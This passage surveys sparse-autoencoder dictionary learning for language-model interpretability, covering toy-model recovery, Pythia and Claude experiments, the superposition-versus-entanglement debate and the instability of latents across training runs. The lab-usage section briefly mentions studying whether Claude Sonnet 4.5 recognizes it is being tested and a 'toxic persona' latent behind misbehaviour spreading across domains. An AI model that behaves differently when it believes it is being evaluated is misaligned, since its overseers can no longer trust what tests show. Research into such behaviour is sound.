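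When the dictionary had the right number of atoms, the autoencoder recovered the true ones if the weight of the L1 penalty was between about 0.03 and 0.3. Dictionaries up to eight times that size also recovered nearly all of the true atoms, though larger dictionaries needed a stronger penalty. This may be partly because the Conjecture team divided the penalty by the number of atoms, which weakened it as the dictionary grew. Sharkey later called dividing it this way a mistake.

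Reconstruction error could not identify the right settings, because an autoencoder with too weak a penalty reconstructs well with the wrong atoms. The team therefore looked for signs that don't require the true atoms:

- Dead latents, which are never active, appeared when the dictionary was too large or the penalty too strong.
- Over the right range of penalties, the reconstruction error hardly changed, and then it rose sharply.
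- Dictionaries of the right size agreed best with larger dictionaries. The reasoning was that there are many ways for a dictionary to be wrong but only one way to be right.

They then trained autoencoders on a small six-layer language model, and the three signs no longer gave the same answer. In the layer they took as typical, even the largest dictionaries had no dead latents, and dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different atoms. The team could not tell whether the dictionaries were too small, the training too short or the activations too noisy, or whether the model had no consistent feature directions.

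The post offered very weak evidence that a model with 256-dimensional vectors might represent over 100,000 features, and warned that finding the features of a large model could cost more than training it. Sharkey later regretted giving the estimate of 100,000 because readers took it too seriously, and strongly suspected that the autoencoders had not been trained for long enough.

The synthetic result held up better. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reproduced it and released code, which mattered because the original code was proprietary. According to the post, Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai had also replicated the result. The post's stated next steps were to try the method on real transformers and to score the results with automated interpretability.

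### Pythia and the comparison with other directions

Huben and colleagues did this in 2023, in a project that Sharkey supervised. They mainly studied two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and decomposed the vectors that a transformer passes from layer to layer (the residual stream), which have 512 and 1,024 entries. Their autoencoder used the same matrix in both directions:

a = ReLU(Dᵀx + b),  x̂ = Da

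The encoder has the same form as the recovery step of the toy network. Training used 5 to 50 million activations and minimized squared error plus an L1 penalty. It took less than an hour on one graphics processor, far less than training the language model took.

They scored latents by the method that Bills and colleagues had used for neurons. GPT-4 wrote the descriptions, and GPT-3.5 predicted each latent's activity on five strongly activating pieces of text and five random ones. These are the first five latents of one dictionary, in arbitrary order:

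| GPT-4's description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and references to court cases | 0.19 |

The descriptions sound plausible, but the second predicts nothing and the fifth very little. The fourth latent doesn't look monosemantic either.

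Huben and colleagues compared the scores of 150 latents with those of 150 directions from each of four alternatives: the coordinates of the residual stream, random directions, PCA and ICA. The latents scored clearly higher on average in the early layers. By layer 4 they were about level with ICA, the best alternative, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage. Scores on random text alone were much lower for every method, but the latents still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in the early layers.

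Dictionaries with fewer atoms than dimensions scored about as well as overcomplete ones. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations more accurately, so they described more of the model with about equally readable parts. But the scores are evidence only for sparse directions, and not for superposition, the idea that the model has more features than dimensions.

### Does the model use these directions?

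Huben and colleagues also tested whether a few latents control a particular behaviour. Given a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, the model should predict "Bob". A second version of the sentence has Vanessa in place of Bob. The researchers ran the model on both, then changed some latents in the first run to their values from the second:

x′ = x + Σⱼ (āⱼ − aⱼ)dⱼ

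The sum runs over the chosen latents, aⱼ is latent j's value for the Bob sentence, and āⱼ is its value for the Vanessa sentence. If the chosen latents carry the relevant information, the model's predictions should move towards those for the Vanessa sentence. An automatic search used 50 examples to rank the latents by how much each contributed.

In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, changing a relatively small number of latents brought the predictions closer to the target than changing the same number of PCA components, and with smaller edits. This advantage came from sparsity, since a dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty didn't have it. However, with a stronger penalty, the predictions stayed further from the target no matter how many latents were changed, because the dictionaries had lost more of the information in the activations.

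Individual latents also affected the model's predictions in sensible ways. One was active for certain apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict "s" next. Others were active for the apostrophes in words such as "I'll" and "don't".

The dictionaries were far from complete. When Huben and colleagues replaced the vectors in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with their reconstructions, the model's perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between) rose from 25 to 40, an increase in loss of about 0.47 nats per token. In feed-forward layers, many latents were dead. With twice as many latents as neurons, sometimes fewer than half were active often enough to score, so the usable dictionary was not overcomplete. Huben and colleagues also found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no point that stood out as the natural one, and took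 this as some evidence against a single correct decomposition.

### Why Bricken and colleagues chose a weak encoder

A few weeks later, Bricken and colleagues published a much more detailed study of a smaller model, a one-layer transformer with 512 feed-forward neurons, trained on 100 billion tokens. This model was convenient to study because it took little compute to train, probably had fewer features than a larger model, and had outputs that depend almost linearly on the feed-forward activations. They acknowledge that this near-linearity makes linear features more likely, and so makes the results less certain to hold for deeper models.

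*Towards Monosemanticity* tried several classical dictionary learning methods before settling on the autoencoder for two reasons. The first was that an autoencoder can easily train on billions of activations. The second was a worry that iterative methods are "too strong". Exact sparse recovery is NP-hard, so the language model can't be doing it, and a powerful search might find features that the model itself can't read. An autoencoder's encoder is a linear step followed by a ReLU, much like a feed-forward layer, so it should recover roughly what the model can.

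This is no guarantee, since an encoder of similar power may still extract features other than those the layer uses, or miss some because of the amortization gap.

Bricken and colleagues trained all the dictionaries on 8 billion activations because more data made the latents look sharper and easier to interpret. During training, they periodically reset dead latents to represent inputs that the dictionary reconstructed badly. They found no single number that measured success. A measure based on total information, for example, could favour dictionaries with hundreds of latents active at once. They relied instead on reconstruction error, how many latents were alive and how often they fired, tests with synthetic data, and their own interpretation of the latents.

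### One latent in detail

The best evidence comes from a few latents for contexts that a computer can recognize, such as Arabic script. Bricken and colleagues compared one latent's activity with an automatic test for Arabic text. Arabic makes up 0.13% of tokens in the training text, but 81% of the tokens that activated this latent. That share rose from 25% at the weakest activations to 98% at the strongest.

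The latent did not respond to all Arabic text. For instance, it was not active on the prefix "al-", but another latent was active in exactly those places. Over 40 million tokens, the first latent's activity had a correlation of 0.74 with the automatic test.

No neuron responded to Arabic the way the latent did. Across every neuron's top 20 examples, Arabic appeared only once in total. The neuron most correlated with the latent responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and the latent's direction had sizeable weights on 27 neurons. Superposition predicts this, since languages rarely occur together and so can share neurons without much interference.

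The autoencoder was trained only on the model's activations, so the model's output provided an independent check on the latent's label. Removing the latent made Arabic tokens less likely wherever they occurred. The team also fixed the latent at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers, and the continuations changed to match the label. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a latent whose activity correlated with the first one's at 0.91.

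Bricken and colleagues chose these latents because they are easy to test, so they also needed evidence about typical ones. One team member scored randomly chosen latents and neurons from 0 to 14, based on how confidently, consistently and specifically each could be interpreted. The examples included weak as well as strong activations, which avoided the main weakness of earlier ratings. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, although the scores came from a single rater who was not independent.

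### What was new compared with earlier dictionaries

The equation x ≈ Da and the L1 penalty were decades old, and Yun and colleagues had already applied a dictionary to a transformer in 2021. The clearest change was in the amount of data:

| Work | Data vectors | Dimensions | Atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olshausen and Field, image patches | About 400,000 | 256 | 192 |
| Subramanian and colleagues, word vectors | 15,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
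| Huben and colleagues, Pythia-70M | 5 to 50 million | 512 | 1,024 in the main comparison |
| Bricken and colleagues, one-layer model | 8 billion | 512 | 512 to 131,072 |

A vocabulary has a limited number of words, but a language model produces a new activation for every token it processes, so researchers can generate as much data as they have the resources to use. Finding rare features takes a lot of data. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens would appear about 8,000 times in 8 billion activations, but probably not at all in 400,000.

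Earlier work had used overcomplete dictionaries. Faruqui and colleagues used ten atoms per dimension for word vectors, more than the eight in the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues later studied most closely. The largest dictionary in that later work had 256 atoms per dimension. Superposition also gave researchers a reason to expect more features than dimensions, whereas earlier work had mostly chosen large dictionaries because they performed better on later tasks.

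Network Dissection had already automated labelling, but it could only choose from a fixed list of concepts. A language model can describe any concept it can detect. It can also do this for thousands of latents, which would take people far too long to examine with the word intrusion test. The descriptions have the same weaknesses already found in explanations of neurons.

Researchers had also intervened on learned representations before. Goh had added atoms to vectors and looked at the resulting faces and captions, and Radford and colleagues had fixed the value of the sentiment neuron. In the 2023 papers, researchers removed or replaced learned latents inside a language model and measured the change in its predictions. Huben and colleagues also compared this change with the effect of intervening on other directions. These experiments gave more direct evidence of what the model uses.

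### From toy models to Claude and GPT-4

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic applied the same method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes three dictionaries for the residual stream at the model's middle layer. The team first ran smaller experiments, in which the training loss fell predictably as computation increased. They used the results to choose the number of training steps for the largest dictionary.

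| Latents | Dead latents | Latents still in use |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 million | 2% | About 1 million |
| About 4 million | 35% | About 2.7 million |
| About 34 million | 65% | About 12 million |

The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many working latents. In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

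Some latents represented more abstract concepts than those in the one-layer model. One responded to errors in code across several programming languages, including misspelled variables and division by zero, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. When the team artificially raised its value, the model reported an error in correct code. When they made it strongly negative, the model ignored a real error and gave the output the correct code would have produced. Another latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the team set this latent to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Setting a latent to such an extreme value shows how it can affect the output, but reveals less about what it does in ordinary use.

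The team also checked that the dictionary's latents did not simply duplicate neurons. Of the latents they sampled, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. Claude 3 Opus used written explanations to predict the activity of 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, and its predictions were significantly better for the latents.

In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Gao, la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI described training a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. They replaced the L1 penalty with Makhzani and Frey's rule of keeping the *k* largest values. With this rule and some changes to training, only 7% of the latents were dead. When the reconstructions replaced GPT-4's activations, however, the model performed only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation.

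Laboratories have since used sparse dictionaries mainly for research and for examining models before release. Google DeepMind published hundreds of autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models in 2024, so outside researchers would not have to train their own. In 2025, OpenAI researchers used a dictionary to find a latent for a "toxic persona" that helps explain why training a model on bad advice in one area can make it behave badly in others. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes using latents to study whether the model recognizes that it is being tested. In the same year, however, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave the method lower priority after disappointing results on practical tasks. It is uncertain how much laboratories rely on sparse dictionaries in 2026, because they publish selected investigations rather than a full account of their internal tools.

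## Is superposition the same problem as entanglement?

Disentanglement researchers call a representation entangled if its coordinates mix several factors of variation. Researchers who train sparse autoencoders on language models use two newer words, polysemanticity and superposition, to describe a similar difficulty. In *EIS V: Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* (2023), Stephen Casper of MIT argued that the newer words mostly rename an existing problem.

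### Casper's criticism

Casper traces the vocabulary through these works:

- 1989: Thorpe writes about "distributed coding".
- 2012: Bengio, Courville and Vincent write about "entanglement". Casper believes this was the word's first use in deep learning, though the rough idea goes back at least to 2007.
- 2016: Arora and colleagues call words with several meanings "polysemous" and describe their vectors as superpositions.
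- 2017: Olah and colleagues describe neurons in a vision network that seem to detect several unrelated things.
- 2019: Losch and colleagues use "semantic bottlenecking" for a way to create a disentangled layer.
- 2020: Olah and colleagues call such neurons "polysemantic", and also write about "superposition".

"Entanglement" was by far the more common term in deep learning when the 2017 and 2020 papers appeared. According to Casper, the 2017 paper did not mention the entanglement literature, and the 2020 paper mentioned it once, without a citation. He accepts that the researchers seem to have known about it, and that the 2022 paper on toy models discussed it much more thoroughly. But he makes a similar complaint about softmax linear units, in which neurons compete to be active. Such competition was an old method for reducing entanglement, and AlexNet had used a form of it in 2012.

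Casper concludes that two groups have been working on the same problem under different names, and suspects that the new terms helped isolate them from each other. A simpler cause may be the advice he had often heard people in AI safety give junior researchers, which was to start projects instead of reading much of the literature. Following that advice could isolate a group whatever terms it used.

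### The replies

Some readers agreed. One added that causal scrubbing, a safety group's method for testing explanations of networks, seemed to overlap with earlier work on causal abstraction by Geiger, Icard and Potts. Another reader strongly disagreed, arguing that reframing and reinventing ideas is valuable and that Casper had attacked a weak version of the case for it.

A third reader did not think it was necessarily bad for two groups to work on the same idea under different names. Casper answered that the different terms had confused and limited him. He also said that disentanglement researchers had produced several valuable methods for building interpretable networks, while AI safety researchers had not.

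The same reader then replied that it is normal for groups within a field to use different vocabularies for the same topic, but that it becomes a problem if a group is so isolated that it wastes effort or confuses people. To show that this had happened, Casper would need to name a result that someone had presented as new and an older paper that already contained it. Two groups publish on the same topic far more often than they do the same technical work.

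Casper did not name an earlier paper that ran the same experiments as the toy models. Elhage and colleagues say they know of no earlier work that unambiguously demonstrated superposition of features in a neural network. Casper's closest example is the competition between neurons in AlexNet, which its designers used to improve accuracy rather than to make neurons easier to interpret.

His complaint about citations is stronger. *Scaling Monosemanticity* later acknowledged that several papers on embeddings had anticipated modern thinking about superposition in different words. Even there, it describes Yun and colleagues' 2021 dictionary for BERT as not overcomplete, although the dictionary had more atoms than dimensions.

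### Where the two research programmes differ

Elhage and colleagues describe four properties that a representation might have, each stricter than the one before:

1. Decomposability: the representation consists of features that people can understand independently.
2. Linearity: each feature corresponds to a direction.
3. No superposition: there are no more features than dimensions.
4. Alignment with the axes: each feature has its own neuron.

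Disentanglement research usually aims for the fourth property. A representation in superposition lacks the third, so it can't have the fourth either. But a representation can also have the first three properties and lack only the fourth, if its feature directions don't line up with the axes.

| | Disentanglement research | Superposition research |
|---|---|---|
| Features compared with dimensions | Usually as many or fewer | More |
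| When separation happens | While training a new model | Usually afterwards, by analysing a finished model |
| Preferred axes | None by default, so training has to create them | Present in feed-forward layers, mostly absent from word vectors and the residual stream |
| What makes recovery possible | Extra information, such as labels or pairs of inputs | Few features active at once, with directions that add up |

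There are exceptions on both sides. "Softmax Linear Units" trains a new model to separate features, and one branch of independent component analysis allows more latent variables than observed ones.

Elhage and colleagues distinguish the two problems largely by whether a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that its design gives the neuron axes a special role, as in a feed-forward layer. The latent space of a generative model has no such axes by default, and disentanglement methods try to create them. In a layer with a privileged basis, many neurons already respond cleanly to one feature, so a polysemantic neuron is an anomaly, and superposition is a hypothesis about its cause.

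This distinction matters less than it first appears. Elhage and colleagues note that superposition can occur in word vectors, which have no privileged basis. Huben and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the residual stream, which doesn't clearly have a privileged basis either, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* did the same. In these cases, researchers have to find the right axes, just as they do in disentanglement.

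The number of features makes a more fundamental difference. If a layer has two features in two dimensions, and their directions don't lie on the same line, one matrix multiplication can give each feature its own coordinate. No matrix can do this for three features in two dimensions, because a linear function of the plane has at most two independent outputs. Recovering all three takes a non-linear step, such as a ReLU or a search for the sparsest code, and even that works only if few are active at once. *Scaling Monosemanticity* therefore places dictionary learning within the broader disentanglement literature but closer to compressed sensing, which also assumes more latent factors than observed dimensions.

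Superposition might help explain why disentanglement is difficult. Elhage and colleagues suggest that data may depend on many rare features that matter little individually but a lot together. A generative model with few latents would then have to superpose them.

The usual Gaussian prior could add to the pressure to mix features. A feature that is zero 90% of the time, and otherwise uniform between −1 and 1, has an excess kurtosis of 15, compared with 0 for a Gaussian. The sum of 30 such independent features has an excess kurtosis of only 0.5. A latent that mixes many sparse features therefore fits the prior much better than a latent that represents only one. Elhage and colleagues had not tested whether this happens in trained models.

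### Polysemanticity without superposition, and the reverse

Suppose a layer with two neurons represents an object's position and size, but with the axes turned by 45 degrees, as in the earlier example of two latents. Each neuron responds to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic, but there is no superposition because there are only as many features as neurons. A later layer that takes weighted sums can use this representation as easily as one with a separate neuron for each feature.

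Word vectors are the opposite case. Arora and colleagues described 300-dimensional vectors with about 2,000 atoms, which is superposition if the atoms are real features. But the vectors have no polysemantic neurons in the strict sense, because Elhage and colleagues usually reserve "neuron" for coordinates in a privileged basis, which word vectors lack.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) explains that superposition in a layer with true neurons always makes some of them polysemantic. The number affected can be small. If a layer with 100 neurons represents 101 features, 100 of the features could each have their own neuron and the last could be spread over two of those neurons, leaving the other 98 monosemantic.

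Bereska and colleagues also point out that the usual disentanglement scores measure statistical independence, not how many features a layer squeezes into its neurons. To measure the latter, they train a sparse autoencoder and calculate each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs. For a layer with *N* neurons, their measure is

ψ = F/N,  where F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

F is the effective number of features. Five equally active latents in a layer of two neurons give F = 5 and ψ = 2.5, and any ψ above 1 counts as superposition. The 45-degree example has two features in two neurons, so ψ is 1 if both features are equally active and the autoencoder finds them. The layer would still score badly on disentanglement, because each neuron depends equally on both features.

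In toy models, ψ had a correlation of 0.94 with the known amount of superposition. But ψ also depends on how evenly the features are active. If one of the five latents accounts for 90% of the activation and the others share the rest equally, ψ falls to about 0.8, even though there are still more features than neurons.

Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, provides some evidence that polysemanticity and superposition can change in opposite directions. Earlier work found that dropout can make neurons more polysemantic, because the network stores features redundantly in several neurons. Bereska and colleagues found that dropout reduced superposition, and suggested that it limits how many features the network can hold.

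### What does "monosemantic" mean?

Comparing the two fields is harder because "monosemantic" has no agreed test. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) identifies five criteria in current research:

1. The unit is active on a coherent set of inputs.
2. It reliably detects a particular concept.
3. A short description in ordinary language explains its behaviour.
4. It has a single causal role in the model's computation.
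5. It can't be split into smaller components.

A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. Bricken and colleagues' latent for Arabic is easy to describe, and its strongest activations are almost all on Arabic text, but it does not activate on the prefix "al-", so it does not detect Arabic reliably. A latent for base64 text may activate on a coherent set of inputs, yet a larger dictionary can split it into several latents.

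Recent scores also test different criteria. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) tests coherence by having a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how clearly a list of concepts points to one theme. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues measure how well a unit's activations separate different concepts, which is closer to detection. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) scores an explanation by how much better it predicts activations on new inputs than an uninformative guess does.

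According to *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a unit is monosemantic if and only if it corresponds to a single variable that matters causally in the model's computation and splitting it further would not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The other criteria either provide inconclusive evidence or describe units that are easier for people to understand. None of the three scores above requires changing a unit and observing the effect on the model, so by this standard they provide only indirect evidence.

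Requiring a unit to have a short description is a particularly poor choice, because the unit might represent one variable that the observer doesn't know. One online commenter imagines a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. Someone unfamiliar with thermodynamics would see it respond both to heat and to the mixing of gases, and might call it polysemantic. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) also warns that a structurally well-defined unit may not match any human category. In its tests, however, more stable units tended to be more monosemantic, with a rank correlation of 0.71 across 40 combinations of data set, model and autoencoder.

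Under the second condition, whether a latent is monosemantic depends on what is being explained. The base64 latent could be monosemantic if we are explaining how a model recognizes encodings, but not if we are explaining how it predicts the next character. Disentanglement research has the same difficulty, since "position" can be treated as one factor or two.

### What carries over

If the two problems overlap, methods from one field should help in the other. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this by applying disentanglement scores to sparse autoencoders. They generated sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, then analysed activations from the small language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

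The autoencoders scored high on disentanglement, meaning most latents concerned only one concept, but low on completeness, because each concept was spread over many latents. A probe for one concept generally needed about ten latents before its accuracy stopped improving. Eastwood and Williams proposed these scores in 2018 for generative models, and using both here distinguished two failures that a single measure of monosemanticity could have confused.

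Despite the high disentanglement scores, when the researchers changed the latent most closely associated with a concept, other concepts often changed too. A latent can be correlated with only one concept in the data and still affect several in the model's output.

Training methods carried over as well. One autoencoder in the study learned from differences between the activations for pairs of inputs, much as Locatello and colleagues had used pairs of images. It was among the best of the unsupervised methods, and it identified concepts about as well even when two of them almost always occurred together in the training data. Supervised probes still did better in most conditions.

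The groups are less separate than they were in 2023. Casper and several Anthropic researchers contributed to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) draws on research into independent causal mechanisms and proposes making features almost perpendicular, so that changing one has less effect on the others. It calls the underlying problem "feature entanglement".

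*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) defines disentanglement as converting a polysemantic signal into a monosemantic component. That definition covers both the two rotated features and three features in two dimensions. Using the same term for both can hide the fact that a matrix can separate only the two rotated features.

Casper was right that both fields must choose among many representations that fit the data equally well, and that older results on this problem apply to sparse autoencoders. But he overstated the similarity by treating superposition as just another name for entanglement. Under superposition, knowing every feature's direction still leaves the problem of working out which features are active, and methods that assume one dimension per factor cannot solve it.

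## Which weaknesses of the earlier methods returned in sparse autoencoders?

Locatello and colleagues trained thousands of generative models and found that the random start alone explained much of the difference between good and bad ones. Sparse autoencoders also start from random weights. If two runs on the same activations return different dictionaries, neither can be a complete list of what the model represents.

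### Do two runs find the same dictionary?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2026, first circulated in 2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the initial weights. The latents of a dictionary have no natural order, so they paired the latents of two runs one-to-one, choosing the pairs that maximized the average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder weights and once with the decoder weights. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

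With about 131,000 latents on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, two runs shared only 30% of their latents. With 32,768 latents on the much smaller Pythia-160M, they shared 42%. Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one run still had no counterpart in the other eight. Larger dictionaries and more active latents per input reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty shared more latents across runs than those that keep the *k* largest values.

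Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reached a much more optimistic conclusion in *Position*. Using the same one-to-one pairing on Pythia-160M, they reported an average similarity of 0.80 for autoencoders that keep the *k* largest values. These autoencoders were among the most consistent of the seven designs they tested.

Part of the disagreement comes from the measure, since an average can be high even when many pairs match poorly. Song and colleagues' average similarity was 0.80, but about 2,700 of their 16,400 pairs had a similarity below 0.58. They also used half as many latents, studied the residual stream instead of a feed-forward layer, and picked the settings that made each design most consistent. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which tries to improve consistency by constraining the weights, makes results easier to compare by reporting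 the average similarity, the share of latents above 0.7 and Paulo and Belrose's stricter count.

The measure can't explain why L1 autoencoders came out ahead in one study and behind in the other. Tuning may be responsible, since Song and colleagues found that their L1 dictionaries contained many rarely active latents, which lowered the average, but nobody seems to have settled this.

Both studies found that the rarest latents are the least repeatable. In Song and colleagues' dictionaries, the average similarity was 0.51 for latents active fewer than about two times per million tokens and 0.96 for those active more than 26,700 times. Paulo and Belrose add that some frequently active latents also lack counterparts, so frequency does not fully explain repeatability. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used six statistics from a single run to predict which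 latents would reappear in others. The prediction ranked a random stable latent above a random unstable one about 87% of the time, compared with 61% for frequency alone.

Two runs can disagree even when both have found the true features. Song and colleagues generated data from 80 known atoms and trained dictionaries with 160. The learned atoms matched the true ones with an average similarity of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77, because each run can use its spare atoms differently. When the dictionary was too small, with 80 atoms for 800 true ones, these figures fell to 0.75 and 0.60. Researchers do not know which case applies to a real language model.

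### What the unstable latents represent

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of whether latents recur across training runs, trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. It measured how often each latent from one run had a close match in the others. Many latents had a match in almost every run and a smaller group in almost none, so few were near the average of about 75%.

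The unstable latents were less important to the model. Removing them hardly changed the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. The unstable latents also tended to respond to surface features of the text. Automatic explanations used the word "substring" for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones, and the word "phrase" for 4% of unstable latents and 32% of stable ones.

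Gerasimov and colleagues then compared the unstable latents of different runs as a group. The latents did not match individually, but together they covered much the same part of activation space. This resembles the rotated Gaussian latents that a VAE cannot distinguish. In data generated from known features, the autoencoders also recovered the right subspace without recovering the features. The overlap in GPT-2 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the unstable latents spread over roughly 60% of the layer's dimensions, and two regions that large would overlap a good deal by chance.

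### Attempts to make dictionaries repeatable

Gerasimov and colleagues used the differences between training runs to reduce instability. They pooled the latents of several runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new autoencoder with those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder and had far fewer unstable latents. The further training made some latents less stable, which suggests that unstable directions help somewhat with reconstruction.

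Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, instead restricted where atoms can point. In an ordinary autoencoder, an atom can be any direction at all. In theirs, it has to be a weighted average of real activations, with weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. Averaging over every activation would be too expensive, so they first grouped the data into 32,000 clusters and used the cluster centres:

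D = WC + Λ

Here the rows of C are the centres, each row of W holds the weights for one atom, each row of D is an atom, and Λ is a correction that lets atoms differ slightly from the averages. The table shows the results for DINOv2, a vision network, with dictionaries of 2,000 atoms. Agreement is the average similarity between matched atoms from different runs.

| Method | Variance explained | Agreement between runs |
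|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with L1 penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| Autoencoder, *k* largest values | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Semi-non-negative matrix factorization | 67.4% | 0.93 |
| Archetypal autoencoder with correction | 89.3% | 0.93 |

The older factorization method was already repeatable but reconstructed the data badly. The archetypal version was good at both. (The first two rows also agree with Paulo and Belrose about L1 penalties.)

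Some of this agreement might come from a shared starting point. In the published pseudocode, each atom starts exactly at one of the cluster centres, so runs that use the same centres in the same order would begin with the same dictionary. The atoms are also less distinct than in the ordinary version. The two most similar atoms had a cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.73, and the classical uniqueness conditions require this similarity to be low. Fel and colleagues tested only vision networks.

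Wang and colleagues' ordered autoencoder did well on artificial data but had mixed results on Gemma-2-2B. Its first thousand or so latents were more consistent between runs than those of the alternatives, but its full dictionary of 4,096 was less consistent.

### Readable latents from a network that has learned nothing

Bolukbasi and colleagues had found that people see patterns in random directions of BERT about as often as in its neurons. Heap and colleagues took this test further in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations, and had a language model explain and score the latents. In many settings, the scores were similar to those for the trained models.

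A transformer with random weights still receives a different vector for each token, and its layers do not erase the difference. An autoencoder can therefore find latents that respond to one word, and "the word 'lion'" is an easy explanation to write and to check. A random network cannot have a latent for something that must be learned, such as an error in code. A high average explanation score is therefore not evidence that a trained model's latents reflect learning, though the result doesn't show that those latents are meaningless.

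The seed experiments also show that a readable latent won't necessarily appear in another run. Paulo and Belrose scored explanations by how accurately a language model could use them to tell texts that activate a latent from texts that do not, so guessing would score 0.5. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.87, but its counterpart in the second run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something else. Readability and repeatability are still related, since latents that more runs shared had better scores on average, and Song and colleagues found that matched latents with similar directions usually received similar explanations.

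A stricter test is whether a dictionary contains directions that the network is known to use. In an image classifier, these include the weight vectors in the last layer, one for each class. Fel and colleagues found the atom closest to each class vector and averaged the similarities. On the classifier ConvNeXt, the ordinary autoencoder scored 0.17, whether it had 512 atoms or 32,000. For comparison, 32,000 random directions in a layer of 2,048 neurons would score about 0.1. The archetypal version reached 0.56 with its largest dictionary, but it had an advantage. Activations for images of one class tend to lie close together in the last layer, so an average of them is likely to point roughly towards the class vector.

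In another of their tests, each image was a collage of four objects, such as gems, from a set of 9 to 20. The dictionary had one atom per object, and they checked whether each object had a latent that was active when the object was present. Ordinary autoencoders were right about 81% of the time, ICA did about as well, and archetypal autoencoders were right about 95% of the time. Always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time, depending on the size of the set, so the ordinary autoencoders had learned little that was useful for this task.

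### One concept in several latents

Sparse word vectors had two components for fruit, and Bricken and colleagues saw a latent for base64 text split into several as the dictionary grew. This is called feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a less visible form of it called absorption. They looked for latents that respond to the first letter of a word, a useful test because anyone can check the right answer. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a latent for words that start with L, which may stay inactive on "lion" because a separate latent for "lion" also represents the word's first letter.

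The best-known fix is the Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the nested Russian dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary in which several nested parts, such as the first thousand latents and the first four thousand, each have to reconstruct the input without the rest. The smallest part has too few latents to represent every special case separately, so it has to learn general features such as "punctuation mark", without a later latent for "comma" to cover the exceptions. This reduced absorption but made reconstruction somewhat less accurate.

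Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that splitting may be temporary. They assume that a true set of sparse features exists, and prove that as a dictionary grows, it should recover more of them, starting with the most common. They give the informal example of a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day. With a very small vocabulary, the person might invent the word "sidewalktree". But describing a tree elsewhere would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", so with a larger vocabulary it is better to have separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk".

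They tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. The table uses words that begin with "a" as an example. For each beginning, it gives the share of inputs with that beginning on which a latent was active.

| Dictionary and latent | "ab" | "ap" | "as" | "ah" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 latents, the latent for "a" | 96% | 88% | 99% | 100% |
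| 2,048 latents, the latent for "a" | 24% | 34% | 39% | 100% |
| 2,048 latents, a separate latent for each beginning | 87% | 89% | 78% | – |

In the larger dictionary, three narrower latents had taken over most of the general latent's role. The atom for "ab" was approximately 0.85 times a pure "ab" direction plus 0.36 times the "a" direction, so one active latent could represent both directions. In still larger dictionaries, a latent for "a" reappeared and the narrower ones remained.

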